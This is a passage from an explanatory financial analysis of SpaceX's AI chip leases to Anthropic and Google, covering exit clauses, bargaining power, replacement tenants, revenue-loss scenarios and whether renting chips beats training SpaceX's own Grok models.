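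The middle column is probably closer to what would happen at first if a tenant left. When the leases began in the second quarter, they added $1.6 billion of revenue, but the AI segment's costs before depreciation and share-based pay stayed at about $1.4 billion, so SpaceX was evidently already powering and maintaining the chips. That quarter, its AI research costs fell by $0.2 billion and the cost of serving customers rose by $0.65 billion, as expected if chips moved from research to tenants. SpaceX would still bear most of those costs after a tenant left unless it shut the machines down.

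The test assumes the chips sit idle for a whole quarter, which is harsh because SpaceX would have had 90 days' warning to find another use for them. But Anthropic was still paying a reduced fee at the time, and from January the same departure would remove $9.3 billion a quarter.

SpaceX's fixed costs will be higher by then too. Depreciated over five years, the fourth quarter's AI spending alone would add about $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion to costs in each quarter of that period. The AI segment's total depreciation in the second quarter was $1.9 billion.

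### Is SpaceX safer than a neocloud?

Neoclouds also have to buy chips before they can earn rent from them, and they usually manage this with long contracts. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has borrowed heavily against both its GPUs and its customers' promises to pay. Its contracts typically last two to five years and are take-or-pay, so the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips. A lender can therefore check that the rent due under the contract will repay the loan. The main danger is that the customer goes bankrupt or the neocloud fails to deliver.

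The SpaceX leases give a lender much less to rely on. Google's lease is take-or-pay too, but once notice is allowed, it guarantees only 90 days of payments at a time. A bank that made a five-year loan against the Google lease would be relying on Google to stay, on SpaceX to find another tenant, or on SpaceX's other businesses to cover the debt.

Musk's claim that SpaceX is safer than other companies renting out AI chips depends on Starlink and the launch business. According to EconoTimes, the research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI computing power, to lose their independence by 2030. Companies with no other business therefore seem to be in a weaker position.

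Lenders appear to agree with Musk in part. SpaceX pays an average of 5.855% on its June notes, which the whole company stands behind. Semafor reported an expected yield of about 7.75% on the proposed debt secured by chips, and about 8.3% on its lowest-rated portion. So investors wanted roughly two percentage points more to lend against the chips than to lend to SpaceX itself. Part of that difference may come from timing, since the deals were four months apart and credit markets were volatile in October. The loans may also differ in length.

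In the third quarter, the Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, made an operating profit of $2.37 billion, and the Space segment lost $7 million. Without Customer B, the AI segment would have lost $4.60 billion, and the other two segments' combined profit would have covered only about half of that.

SpaceX looks stronger in cash terms. Without Customer B, its adjusted EBITDA would still have been $3.78 billion. It spent $3.15 billion on equipment for rockets and satellites in the quarter. That would have left about $0.63 billion, the same as its interest bill in the second quarter. So SpaceX could have kept its existing businesses running and paid its lenders, and it had $89.9 billion in reserve. A neocloud that lost a third of its revenue and had no reserve of that size might not have been able to do either.

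But nothing would have been left for AI equipment, on which SpaceX spent $16.4 billion in the same three months. At the third quarter's rate, Connectivity would need more than a year of adjusted EBITDA to cover that amount, even if it bought no satellites. Starlink makes SpaceX more likely to survive losing a large tenant, but it cannot pay for the expansion SpaceX has planned for 2027.

That expansion would also weaken the comparison with neoclouds, because SpaceX would borrow more like one. Gerut cited a forecast from Otto that SpaceX's debt would reach $350 billion in 2029, up from $50.7 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure matches SpaceX's total liabilities, which include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments. Its debt and finance leases were $22.9 billion, so the forecast may also cover more than borrowing. Interest on $350 billion of debt would cost about $20 billion a year at the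 average rate on SpaceX's June notes. Connectivity would earn roughly $14 billion a year in adjusted EBITDA at its third-quarter pace.

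## Why each side might stay or leave

Anthropic or Google should use the exit clause when equivalent capacity elsewhere would cost less than SpaceX's fee, even with the cost of moving included. SpaceX should end a lease when another use of the chips would earn more than the tenant pays, even after any time they sit idle. In early December 2026, Anthropic had a reason to leave on price, but it probably could not have found enough capacity elsewhere. Google could leave more easily, and SpaceX had little reason to end either lease.

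### Why Anthropic needs the lease

Anthropic's long-term suppliers can't yet deliver all the chips it wants. Its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, says its models depend on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slower growth partly to a period of poorer model quality. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and thought Anthropic would need more than the roughly $800 billion of compute it had already committed to buy.

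While chips are this scarce, other suppliers' prices matter less to Anthropic than the revenue it can earn by using the chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. That is an average, and some of the compute went to research that doesn't yet earn revenue, but it suggests that Anthropic could pay well above the usual rate for extra chips and still be better off than without them.

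The short notice period is also useful to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of those customers can cut back with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its compute regardless of how much they use. If demand for Claude fell, the SpaceX lease would be one of the few large bills Anthropic could stop paying within months. That flexibility justifies a higher price for the lease, but it also makes the lease an obvious expense to cut.

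### Why Anthropic might leave

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). SpaceX very likely supplied most or all of that compute. Paying about 11% less for it would have erased the loss, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares.

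Anthropic has also written that it intends to "backfill" short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Much of that capacity will come from Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners provide and manage data centers and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic will give up the SpaceX lease first, because SpaceX has the highest average monthly cost of any supplier Anthropic names and its lease is the only one that either side can end on 90 days' notice. This is consistent with a report that Anthropic's executives told analysts the leases would not continue past the middle of 2027, which Musk disputes.

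Relying on a competitor is another concern. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that would help them compete. Both warnings also apply to SpaceX. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) also raised the possibility of distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model many questions to learn how it works. Musk had acknowledged in court that AI companies generally do this to one another. But distillation needs only a model's answers, which anyone with an account can collect, so hosting Claude adds little to that risk. SpaceX is more likely to learn how much capacity Anthropic uses and how fast its needs are growing, which would help SpaceX negotiate the fee.

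### Where else Anthropic could get chips

Anthropic had about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The table lists the main alternatives to SpaceX. Rijo reports the figure for Google's cloud, and Cape Fear Advisors reports the AMD and TeraWulf plans. Parekh's figures for Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda come from a draft of the prospectus and may have changed.

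| Supplier | Size | Timing or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | $121.3 billion | Up from $114.5 billion a week earlier |
| Amazon's cloud | About $110 billion | Draft figure |
| Microsoft's cloud | About $31 billion | Draft figure |
| Broadcom, for Google-designed chips | More than $160 billion | Draft figure |
| Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds | Up to $86 billion | $34.9 billion of Lambda's part ends if it cannot secure its site; Nscale must try to raise financing |
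| AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt in the first half of 2027; depends on pricing and financing terms |
| TeraWulf, a data center owner | About 401 megawatts | Late 2027 to 2028, on a 20-year lease |

Anthropic was still adding to this list in the autumn. Headlines published alongside 龙's report mention a $13.7 billion agreement with a company called Rum Group and talks about leasing up to one more gigawatt of data center capacity.

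These alternatives are large enough to replace SpaceX. Colossus 1 uses 300 megawatts to power about 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic's full fee might rent 371,000 to 806,000 chips, which at that ratio would draw 0.5 to 1.1 gigawatts, or more if many are newer models. AMD's first gigawatt alone could therefore replace most or all of the SpaceX capacity. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it would benefit as both a supplier and an investor if Anthropic moved work to its chips.

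Timing is the harder problem. Anthropic could leave SpaceX between April and June 2027, but a gigawatt of chips takes months to install and test, and AMD could deliver its first gigawatt as late as the end of June and still be on schedule. TeraWulf's site will open too late to help. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic expects to pay its longer-term suppliers about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. A year of SpaceX at the full rate would cost about $37 billion. SpaceX's chips cost more, so they make up a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity than of its spending, but Anthropic would still find it hard to do without them in the spring.

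Some of the replacements may also arrive late or not at all. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise money or find a site. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of it after September 2027. Musk wrote on X in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose revenue comes only from AI data centers. He would benefit if that were true, because such companies compete with SpaceX for tenants. But if he is right, Anthropic may need SpaceX for longer than it plans.

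Once the replacement chips are running, Anthropic could move work onto any idle ones at little extra cost, because it must pay for much of its long-term compute whether it uses it or not. Staying with SpaceX would cost $3.1 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors made this argument in July, when the fee was less than half as large. The argument holds only if the new chips would otherwise be idle. If use of Claude grows fast enough to fill them, Anthropic will need SpaceX's chips as well.

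### The cost of moving

To leave, Anthropic would have to install its models at other sites, test them on the new machines, and redirect users' requests without interrupting service. It would probably pay for both sets of chips for a while. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, counting duplicate capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and slower responses for users.

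That estimate dates from when the fee was $1.25 billion a month, so moving would have cost 2.4 to 4 months' fees. If the cost grows in proportion to the lease, it would now be $7.4 billion to $12.4 billion. Spread over 24 months, that equals 10% to 17% of SpaceX's fee, so another supplier would have to be at least that much cheaper for the move to pay off. Over 12 months, the discount would have to be 20% to 33%.

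These figures are probably too high for a planned exit. Anthropic has known its notice dates since the autumn and can move work gradually before giving notice. Forlini reported that Anthropic has also spent years building software that distributes work among chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google. This should make leaving SpaceX much easier for Anthropic than for a company whose models run only on Nvidia chips.

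Anthropic can cancel each of its two main agreements separately, so it could give up the one with the older or more expensive chips and keep the other. It would then need fewer replacement chips than if it left entirely, and it could test how badly SpaceX wanted to keep the rest of the business.

### Google

Google needs to rent computing power less than almost any other AI company because it designs its own AI chips, known as TPUs, and runs its own data centers. It can therefore compare SpaceX's fee with the cost of running chips itself, without paying another company's profit margin. It also pays SpaceX more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did under its original terms, though probably for newer chips.

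Google rents from SpaceX because it wanted capacity for Gemini Enterprise sooner than it could build new data centers. Google has also promised some of its own capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, which has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Google may be renting chips from SpaceX partly because it has sold so much of its own capacity, although it has not said so.

Google has financial ties to both SpaceX and Anthropic. In January 2015, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion in SpaceX for just under 10% of its shares. Google's holding gives it a small interest in SpaceX's success, but not enough to make an overpriced lease attractive. Even if Google alone still owned 10%, its share of the $920 million monthly fee would be worth no more than $92 million.

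Google's stake in Anthropic is more important. Google owned 14% of the company, without voting rights or a board seat, according to court documents reported by The New York Times in March 2025. Anthropic has issued many shares since then, and Google has invested more. As a shareholder, Google benefits if Anthropic has enough chips to keep growing, whoever supplies them, but it would prefer that Anthropic spend its money on Google's cloud. If Anthropic left SpaceX, Google could gain a larger order from Anthropic and perhaps a cheaper lease on the chips Anthropic gave up.

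On November 28, Musk wrote on X that "Google has expressed interest in renting more compute from us." He was replying to a user who had compared Google with Anthropic, and he gave no amount, price or date (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). Google did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which was sent outside business hours.

The statement is believable, since AI companies are short of chips and Google has already rented some from SpaceX, but Google could be interested without placing an order. The post appeared about a month before Google could first give notice, when it suited SpaceX to let Anthropic and others know that another large company might take its chips. Kowalski mentioned Musk's claim alongside Google's right to leave in 2027. Google could well want to rent more chips now and keep the right to return them when its own are ready. If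 it signs for more, SpaceX may ask for a new non-cancelable period, as it apparently did with Anthropic.

### SpaceX

SpaceX could end a lease to use the chips for its own AI products or to rent them to a company that pays more. Musk gave the first reason in May, writing in a post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back." None of the published summaries of the lease mentions this condition, and SpaceX doesn't need it because it can give notice without a reason. But the condition is worrying for Anthropic because the chips would be hardest to replace during a severe shortage.

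SpaceX's plans make it less likely that the company will take back Anthropic's chips to train Grok. Musk expects that training to use "maybe 10%" of the company's compute, according to Lange's *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (2026). Ten percent of the total he hopes to reach by the end of 2027 would be about 1.3 gigawatts, which SpaceX could supply from new sites without taking capacity from any customer. Running Grok and Cursor for their users would take more capacity, and construction may fall behind, but SpaceX would have to fall far short of its target before it needed Anthropic's chips for training.

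SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts in August that the company was expanding its capacity both for Grok and for "other leading companies such as Google and Anthropic."

Musk's opinion of Anthropic is harder to predict. He once called its AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK, and in September 2025 he wrote that the company had no chance of winning. By July 2026 he had changed his mind. According to Begeek, he wrote that Anthropic was clearly the current leader in AI and that no other company had released a model as good as its latest. He also promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that would really hurt it, even though it was a competitor.

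As evidence, Musk pointed out that Tesla promised in 2014 not to sue people who used its patents in good faith, and later opened its charging network to other carmakers. He added that SpaceX launches satellites for Starlink's competitors without overcharging them. The launches are the closest comparison because they also earn SpaceX money from a service its rivals need. Begeek was less convinced, noting that Musk has also attacked competitors aggressively and sued OpenAI.

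The promise has little legal weight, and its wording would let SpaceX give 90 days' notice and argue that this was not harmful. Cutting Anthropic off without notice would breach the agreements. Google and every prospective tenant would also see that SpaceX might do the same to them, and they would demand lower fees or stronger contracts. SpaceX's finances protect Anthropic better than Musk's goodwill does, because at full delivery Anthropic would provide about 43% of SpaceX's revenue, much of which SpaceX needs to cover the cost of chips it has already bought.

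### How the right to leave reopens the price

Once the non-cancelable periods end, each lease works like a 90-day contract that renews every day. Either side can give notice and offer to withdraw it in return for a different fee. The other side then has 90 days to agree, find an alternative or let the lease end. If they agree on a new fee but not on a new non-cancelable period, either side can give notice again the next day. They would probably negotiate before anyone gave notice, because SpaceX could begin offering the chips to others as soon as it received notice.

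The exit rules set the limits of that negotiation. Anthropic won't pay more than the market price plus its moving costs, and SpaceX won't accept less than it could earn from someone else. The table applies both rules to Anthropic's full fee of $3.1 billion a month. It assumes that moving would cost Anthropic $7.4 billion, the low end of the scaled estimate, or $0.31 billion a month over 24 months. It also assumes that SpaceX's chips would stand idle for three of those months if Anthropic left, and ignores the running costs SpaceX would save in that time.

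| Market price of similar capacity, per month | Least SpaceX should accept | Most Anthropic should pay | Effect on the $3.1 billion fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 billion | $2.28 billion | $2.91 billion | Anthropic can demand a cut |
| $3.1 billion | $2.71 billion | $3.41 billion | Neither side gains by leaving |
| $3.6 billion | $3.15 billion | $3.91 billion | SpaceX can demand an increase |

On these assumptions, the market price would have to fall to about 10% below the fee before Anthropic could credibly threaten to leave, or rise to about 14% above it before SpaceX could. Between those prices, both would lose if the deal ended, although either might still bluff. Rents for chips, especially older ones, can easily move that far in a year. A smaller fall would be enough if Anthropic could move faster or at lower cost, and a smaller rise would be enough if SpaceX had a tenant ready to take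 over immediately.

The fee may already be too high by this test. If SpaceX supplies Anthropic's more expensive short-term compute, Anthropic is staying because chips are scarce elsewhere, and its bargaining position will improve as each new site opens.

A price cut could lead to a new deal rather than a departure. Musk has left open a renewal at a lower price, and the companies have amended their agreements before. SpaceX could offer Anthropic a discount in exchange for another six or twelve months in which it could not exit. Anthropic would save money, and SpaceX would have income it could show to lenders. The same offer would appeal less to Google, which rents from SpaceX mainly to fill a temporary gap.

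### Who has the stronger hand

SpaceX will probably have more bargaining power than Anthropic when notice first becomes possible in early 2027. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have only 90 days to replace several hundred thousand GPUs, and few suppliers could deliver that many in time. But SpaceX can demand only so much, because if Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion of revenue a quarter while still paying for the chips.

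Bargaining power should shift toward Anthropic in the second half of 2027 if AMD and Anthropic's other suppliers deliver on time. SpaceX's own expansion would add to the shift, because ten more gigawatts would give it far more chips to rent out, and the newest would make those Anthropic already rents less valuable. Delays at Anthropic's suppliers, or another surge in demand for Claude, would keep SpaceX in the stronger position for longer.

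Google starts with the stronger bargaining position. It can replace rented chips with its own, and the fee is a small expense for Google but would be about 13% of SpaceX's revenue at full delivery. SpaceX's position would improve most if another company were willing to pay as much for the same chips. Google's main weakness is that it, too, may not have enough capacity of its own by April.

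## Who could take over the capacity if a customer left

If Anthropic left, SpaceX could probably rent some of the freed chips to others within a few months. Renting out all of them at the same price would be much harder, because few companies can pay $3.1 billion a month.

SpaceX told the SEC on June 1 that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. Anthropic's fee was then $1.25 billion a month, and four days later SpaceX disclosed the Google lease, which brings in 74% as much. The claim was reasonable at the time, but by December SpaceX would have had to replace about 2.5 times as much revenue.

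### SpaceX's other customers and prospects

In May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was discussing similar deals with other companies, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*. The table lists the customers and prospects known by early December and how many leases of each size would match Anthropic's full fee.

| Company | Monthly fee | Position in early December 2026 | Leases needed to match Anthropic |
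|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Tenant since July; either side can give notice | 21 |
| Google | $920 million | Signed in June, full fee since October; wants more, according to Musk | 3.4 |
| Unnamed customer | $1.11 billion | Lease starts December 1 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft | None known | Held talks over the summer | Unknown |
| OpenAI | None | Musk expects no sales | None |

Reflection is too small to take over much of the capacity. It rents GB300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, and will pay up to $6.3 billion if its lease runs through 2029, according to Asianet Newsable. At Google's price per GPU, its fee would pay for about 18,000 chips. Investors last valued Reflection at $25 billion, so a lease costing $37 billion a year would be far more than it, or almost any start-up, could afford.

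Apart from Anthropic, the obvious companies that spend on that scale are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, and all of them plan large data centers of their own. Other companies that rent out computing power depend on the same few customers. According to a headline published alongside 龙's report, Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of the $103 billion of contracts held by the neocloud Nscale.

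Microsoft is the most promising new candidate, having discussed leasing capacity from SpaceX over the summer, according to The Information. OpenAI is the least promising. Musk said on November 18 that SpaceX's outlook assumes no future computing sales to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026). This planning assumption doesn't rule out a deal, but Musk has sued OpenAI and the two companies are direct rivals.

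SpaceX is reportedly already offering new tenants the roughly 50,000 H200s that Anthropic will not renew. At Anthropic's June price per chip, the chips would bring in about $190 million a month, more than Reflection's entire lease. No new tenant was publicly known by early December. A quick deal near that price would support what SpaceX told the SEC, although 50,000 chips are much easier to rent out than several hundred thousand.

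### Who the unnamed customer might be

The $1.11 billion lease with an unnamed customer may be Anthropic's or Google's. If it is Anthropic's, SpaceX would need to replace that revenue too if Anthropic left.

The maximum value of Anthropic's agreements rose by $36 billion between the draft and public versions of its prospectus. That would pay for 32 months at $1.11 billion a month, from December 2026 into the summer of 2029. But the earlier increase, from about $45 billion to $84.5 billion, would pay for almost exactly three years, SpaceX's typical term, at the same fee. One lease can't account for both increases, so at least one of the matches is a coincidence.

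The September lease and SpaceX's new contracts from July may be one deal that the companies agreed in July and closed in September. The July contracts are worth $6.7 billion over six months, which averages almost exactly the September lease's $1.11 billion a month. If the July and September contracts are separate, together they add about $2.2 billion a month. Anthropic's fee has grown by only $1.85 billion, so some of the new business must have gone to another customer, unless SpaceX cut the price of Anthropic's original chips.

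Google is a less likely candidate than Anthropic. In late November, Musk wrote only that Google had "expressed interest" in renting more, an odd way to describe a customer that had already more than doubled its order. The News International mentioned speculation about OpenAI, which is connected to SpaceX through Cursor, but a lease starting in December would contradict Musk's assumption of no sales. Microsoft fits the timing and could afford the fee, but nobody has reported that its talks led to a contract.

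Anthropic is therefore the most likely single candidate, mainly because it also expects the last of its capacity in December. This is an inference, and SpaceX's $100 billion revenue target fits slightly better if the lease belongs to a new customer.

SpaceX's total rents depend heavily on whether Anthropic is the unnamed customer. With Anthropic at its full October fee, the total would be $50 billion a year if it is and $63 billion if it isn't. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026) put the total at $41.1 billion a year in September, which matches the sum of the four published fees with Anthropic still at its June rate.

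### Supply and demand in 2027

Demand for computing power still exceeded supply in November. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius both said customers wanted more than the companies could deliver, according to *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026). Anthropic expected the shortage to last, writing in its draft prospectus that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

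Demand can also grow faster than buyers expect. Anthropic scrambled for capacity this year because it hadn't expected Claude Code and Cowork, its tools for programming and office work, to become so popular, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. But these companies all have reason to stress the shortage, because CoreWeave and Nebius sell capacity and Anthropic was explaining enormous commitments to investors.

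Much more capacity is coming, a lot of it from SpaceX. The 10 gigawatts Musk hopes to add in 2027 are roughly 9 to 20 times what Anthropic's rented chips probably draw. Even the lower target of five gigawatts, which The News International reported in September, would be more than four times as much. SpaceX would need only a small part of this to train Grok, so it would probably be seeking tenants for its new data centers while also trying to replace Anthropic. Those tenants could choose newer chips, so SpaceX would have to rent out the older ones for less.

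Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both hinted at a surplus of computing capacity. EconoTimes reported that Musk warned on October 24 that some capacity in partly built data centers might go unused, and that Altman has said chipmakers projected more chips for OpenAI than the company expected to use. Musk did not name a project or give an amount. A partly built data center can also go unused because it lacks power or money, which would leave less capacity on the market.

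Neoclouds are finding it harder to raise money. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 9.675% when it sold them in June and about 15% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By November 6, the yield on its 2032 bond had passed 16%, according to CNBC reporting cited in Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). At 16%, borrowing another $1 billion would cost CoreWeave $160 million a year in interest. A Korean neocloud also had a poor stock market debut in October, although analysts thought companies like CoreWeave still had other ways to raise money, according to Burns's *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (2026).

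Banks have tightened their lending terms even where large cloud companies guarantee repayment, according to *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report. Mark (2026) wrote in *Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* that lenders were also examining more closely whether customers can leave their contracts. SpaceX's customers will soon be able to do that, but the company can still borrow. Musk said in late October that SpaceX had completed its $40 billion chip financing, according to a headline published alongside 杨's report.

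Expensive credit could help SpaceX by slowing its competitors' construction. 杨 reported that Musk expects most of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge. But if a neocloud went bankrupt, a buyer could get its chips cheaply and rent them out for less than SpaceX charges. Expensive credit would also make it harder for start-ups that pay their rent with investors' money to take on a large lease.

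SpaceX's largest customers can first give notice in early 2027. The shortage of computing power will probably still favor SpaceX then, because most of the capacity planned for that year won't be running yet. The second half of the year is much less certain, and Anthropic should also have more alternatives then.

### Why Anthropic would probably leave in a weak market

Anthropic is most likely to leave when chips are no longer scarce, which is also when SpaceX would find it hardest to replace the lost revenue.

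If new data centers open quickly and rents fall by a quarter, Anthropic could save money by moving to another supplier. A replacement tenant could go to that supplier too, so it would have no reason to pay SpaceX the old price.

A fall in demand for AI would be worse for SpaceX. Anthropic's draft prospectus included $518 billion in planned infrastructure spending, about 80% of it non-cancelable or due regardless of use, KSL reported, but Anthropic could cancel most of SpaceX's share on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic used less of Google's cloud than it had promised, it would have to pay Google the difference, so cutting back there in a slump would save it almost nothing, while leaving SpaceX would save it $3.1 billion a month.

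If Anthropic left, other AI developers would probably have idle machines of their own and little reason to rent the capacity it gave up. Google might end its lease at about the same time, since it can give notice from January. SpaceX would then have two large blocks of chips to rent out and few potential customers.

SpaceX would lose less if Anthropic left for reasons of its own. If Claude lost customers to a rival, that rival would need more chips and might rent them from SpaceX. A quarrel between Musk and Anthropic wouldn't change the market price of computing power. If Anthropic left because its long-term capacity had become available, other companies might still be short of chips, though the extra supply would lower rental prices somewhat.

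SpaceX should expect a replacement tenant to pay less than the average rent forecast, because Anthropic would be more likely to leave if rents fell. Suppose, with invented odds, that rents in 2027 are equally likely to rise by 20%, rise by 10%, stay the same, fall by 20% or fall by 40%. The average is a 6% fall. But moving costs money, so Anthropic would gain by leaving only if rents fell by more than about 10%. That happens in two of the five cases, and the average fall in those two is 30%, so SpaceX should plan for a replacement tenant paying 30% less.

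### What empty capacity would cost

At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $37.2 billion a year. If Anthropic left and the chips went unrented for three months, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion in revenue. If SpaceX then rented them out for 20% less, it would lose another $5.6 billion over the remaining nine months. Its revenue from the chips would fall by about $14.9 billion, or 40%, in the first year.

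The first-year loss is $3.1 billion × [g + (12 − g) × d], where g is the number of empty months and d is the discount as a fraction. The table shows this loss for different values of g and d.

| Months empty | Same rent | 10% less | 20% less | 40% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.7 billion | $7.4 billion | $14.9 billion |
| 1 | $3.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion | $16.7 billion |
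| 3 | $9.3 billion | $12.1 billion | $14.9 billion | $20.5 billion |
| 6 | $18.6 billion | $20.5 billion | $22.3 billion | $26.0 billion |

SpaceX would have 90 days' notice before the gap began, so a three-month gap would mean that getting a new tenant running took about six months from notice. SpaceX would probably rent out the chips in stages. If one tenant took a third of them as soon as the old customer left, another took a third after three months and the last took a third after six, the average gap would still be three months and the loss would be the same.

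Holding out for a better price would rarely increase SpaceX's revenue in the first year. If SpaceX had an offer at 20% less after three months, waiting a fourth month would bring in more money that year only if the discount fell below 10%. But a quick deal at a low price could hurt revenue for longer, because a 20% discount would cost SpaceX $7.4 billion in each following year.

A 20% discount may be optimistic, because Anthropic probably pays a premium for short-term capacity and the oldest chips at Colossus will be about three years old by mid-2027.

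The loss would be smaller if Anthropic ended only one of its two agreements. If that agreement accounted for half of the fee, SpaceX would lose about $7.4 billion in the first year. If Anthropic and Google both left, and SpaceX faced the same gap and discount on both leases, it would lose $19.3 billion.

SpaceX's $51.3 billion in cash would cover any of these losses, but keeping to its building plans would be harder. The $14.9 billion is nearly as much as it spent on AI equipment and buildings in the third quarter.

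## How renting out chips competes with SpaceX's own AI models

SpaceX could also use unrented chips for its own models. But the New York Times reported on November 23, 2026, that Musk had told staff SpaceX trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in AI development, and that renting computing power to rivals would earn more than keeping all of it for SpaceX's own products.

### The New York Times report

The Times relied on three people familiar with the matter and on internal messages its reporters had seen, according to IT之家. SpaceX did not comment, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Neither IT之家 nor Kitson mentioned a reply from Musk.

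Many of the messages came from a group chat with several hundred of SpaceX's AI engineers. In August, Musk briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete." He posted figures there showing that SpaceX was behind its rivals, and made some engineers explain every week why they needed expensive GPUs. He said that wasting GPUs while the company trailed was a betrayal of the team.

In a message that Ehsan quoted, Musk also told staff how he would judge their work: "The only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks." He added that a company that can't pay for its GPUs will "either go bankrupt" or "become a computer rental company."

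SpaceX cut several projects in the same months. In September it closed its AI companions, animated characters that users could talk to. (Kitson calls this a tutoring program, apparently by mistake.) In the autumn it moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok to do office work, to Grok's core models and coding. In November Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI division, broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. He wrote in a memo that the change would focus staff and resources on the most important business priorities. He also repeatedly told a staff meeting that SpaceX was behind Anthropic.

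The Times also reported that in 2025, well before the leases, SpaceX's AI business used less than half of the computing power at Colossus. Executives suggested renting out the rest, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. This supports SpaceX's original description of the capacity as "unused", which it removed from its prospectus in June.

### What a chip has to earn

When SpaceX uses a GPU for Grok, it gives up the rent a tenant would have paid. This lost rent is the opportunity cost of using the chip, and SpaceX comes out ahead only if Grok eventually earns more with the chip than that rent.

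An idle chip earns nothing, so SpaceX loses the full rent by not leasing it. If Colossus had the same 220,000 GPUs in 2025 that Anthropic later rented, and half of them were idle, SpaceX's AI business gave up about $420 million a month in rent at Anthropic's June price. It is harder to compare renting out a chip with using it to train a new model, because the model earns nothing until it is finished and may not sell.

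Suppose SpaceX could rent out 100,000 GPUs at Google's price of $8,364 each per month, for a total of about $10 billion a year, but instead uses them for a year to train a model. If the model succeeds, SpaceX uses the chips to run it for paying customers for the next two years. If it fails, SpaceX rents the chips out for those two years at the same price. Running costs are about the same in each case, so this calculation leaves them out.

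The attempt costs SpaceX the first year's rent, and a successful model has to earn that back on top of the rent for the later years. The income it needs in each of those years is

X = R + [R ÷ (1 + r)] ÷ [p × (1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³)]

where R is the annual rent, p is the chance of success and r is the return SpaceX could earn on its money elsewhere, here 10% a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if training takes two years and leaves only one year of sales.

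| Chance of success | Income needed per year after one year of training | Income needed in the third year after two years of training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.8 billion | $33.1 billion |
| 50% | $21.5 billion | $56.2 billion |
| 25% | $33.0 billion | $102.4 billion |
| 10% | $67.6 billion | $241.0 billion |

If a model has a 50% chance of success, it must earn more than twice the rent for training it to pay better than renting out the chips. One more year of training raises that to more than five times the rent. A developer that trails its rivals is less likely to succeed, so the same rent gives it more reason to stop training than it gives the leader.

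The prospects for using the chips on SpaceX's own models are less discouraging if rents are about to fall. If rents dropped by 40% after the first year, a model with an even chance of success would need to earn $17.5 billion a year instead of $21.5 billion.

It also assumes that the model runs only on the chips that trained it, but a finished model can run on any number of chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. If a successful Grok earned $1.72 for each dollar of rent its chips could bring in, SpaceX would need an 80% chance of success to justify training a model to run on 100,000 chips. If it could run the model on 500,000 chips, a 16% chance would be enough. That is a good reason to train on a small part of a large fleet, as Musk plans to do.

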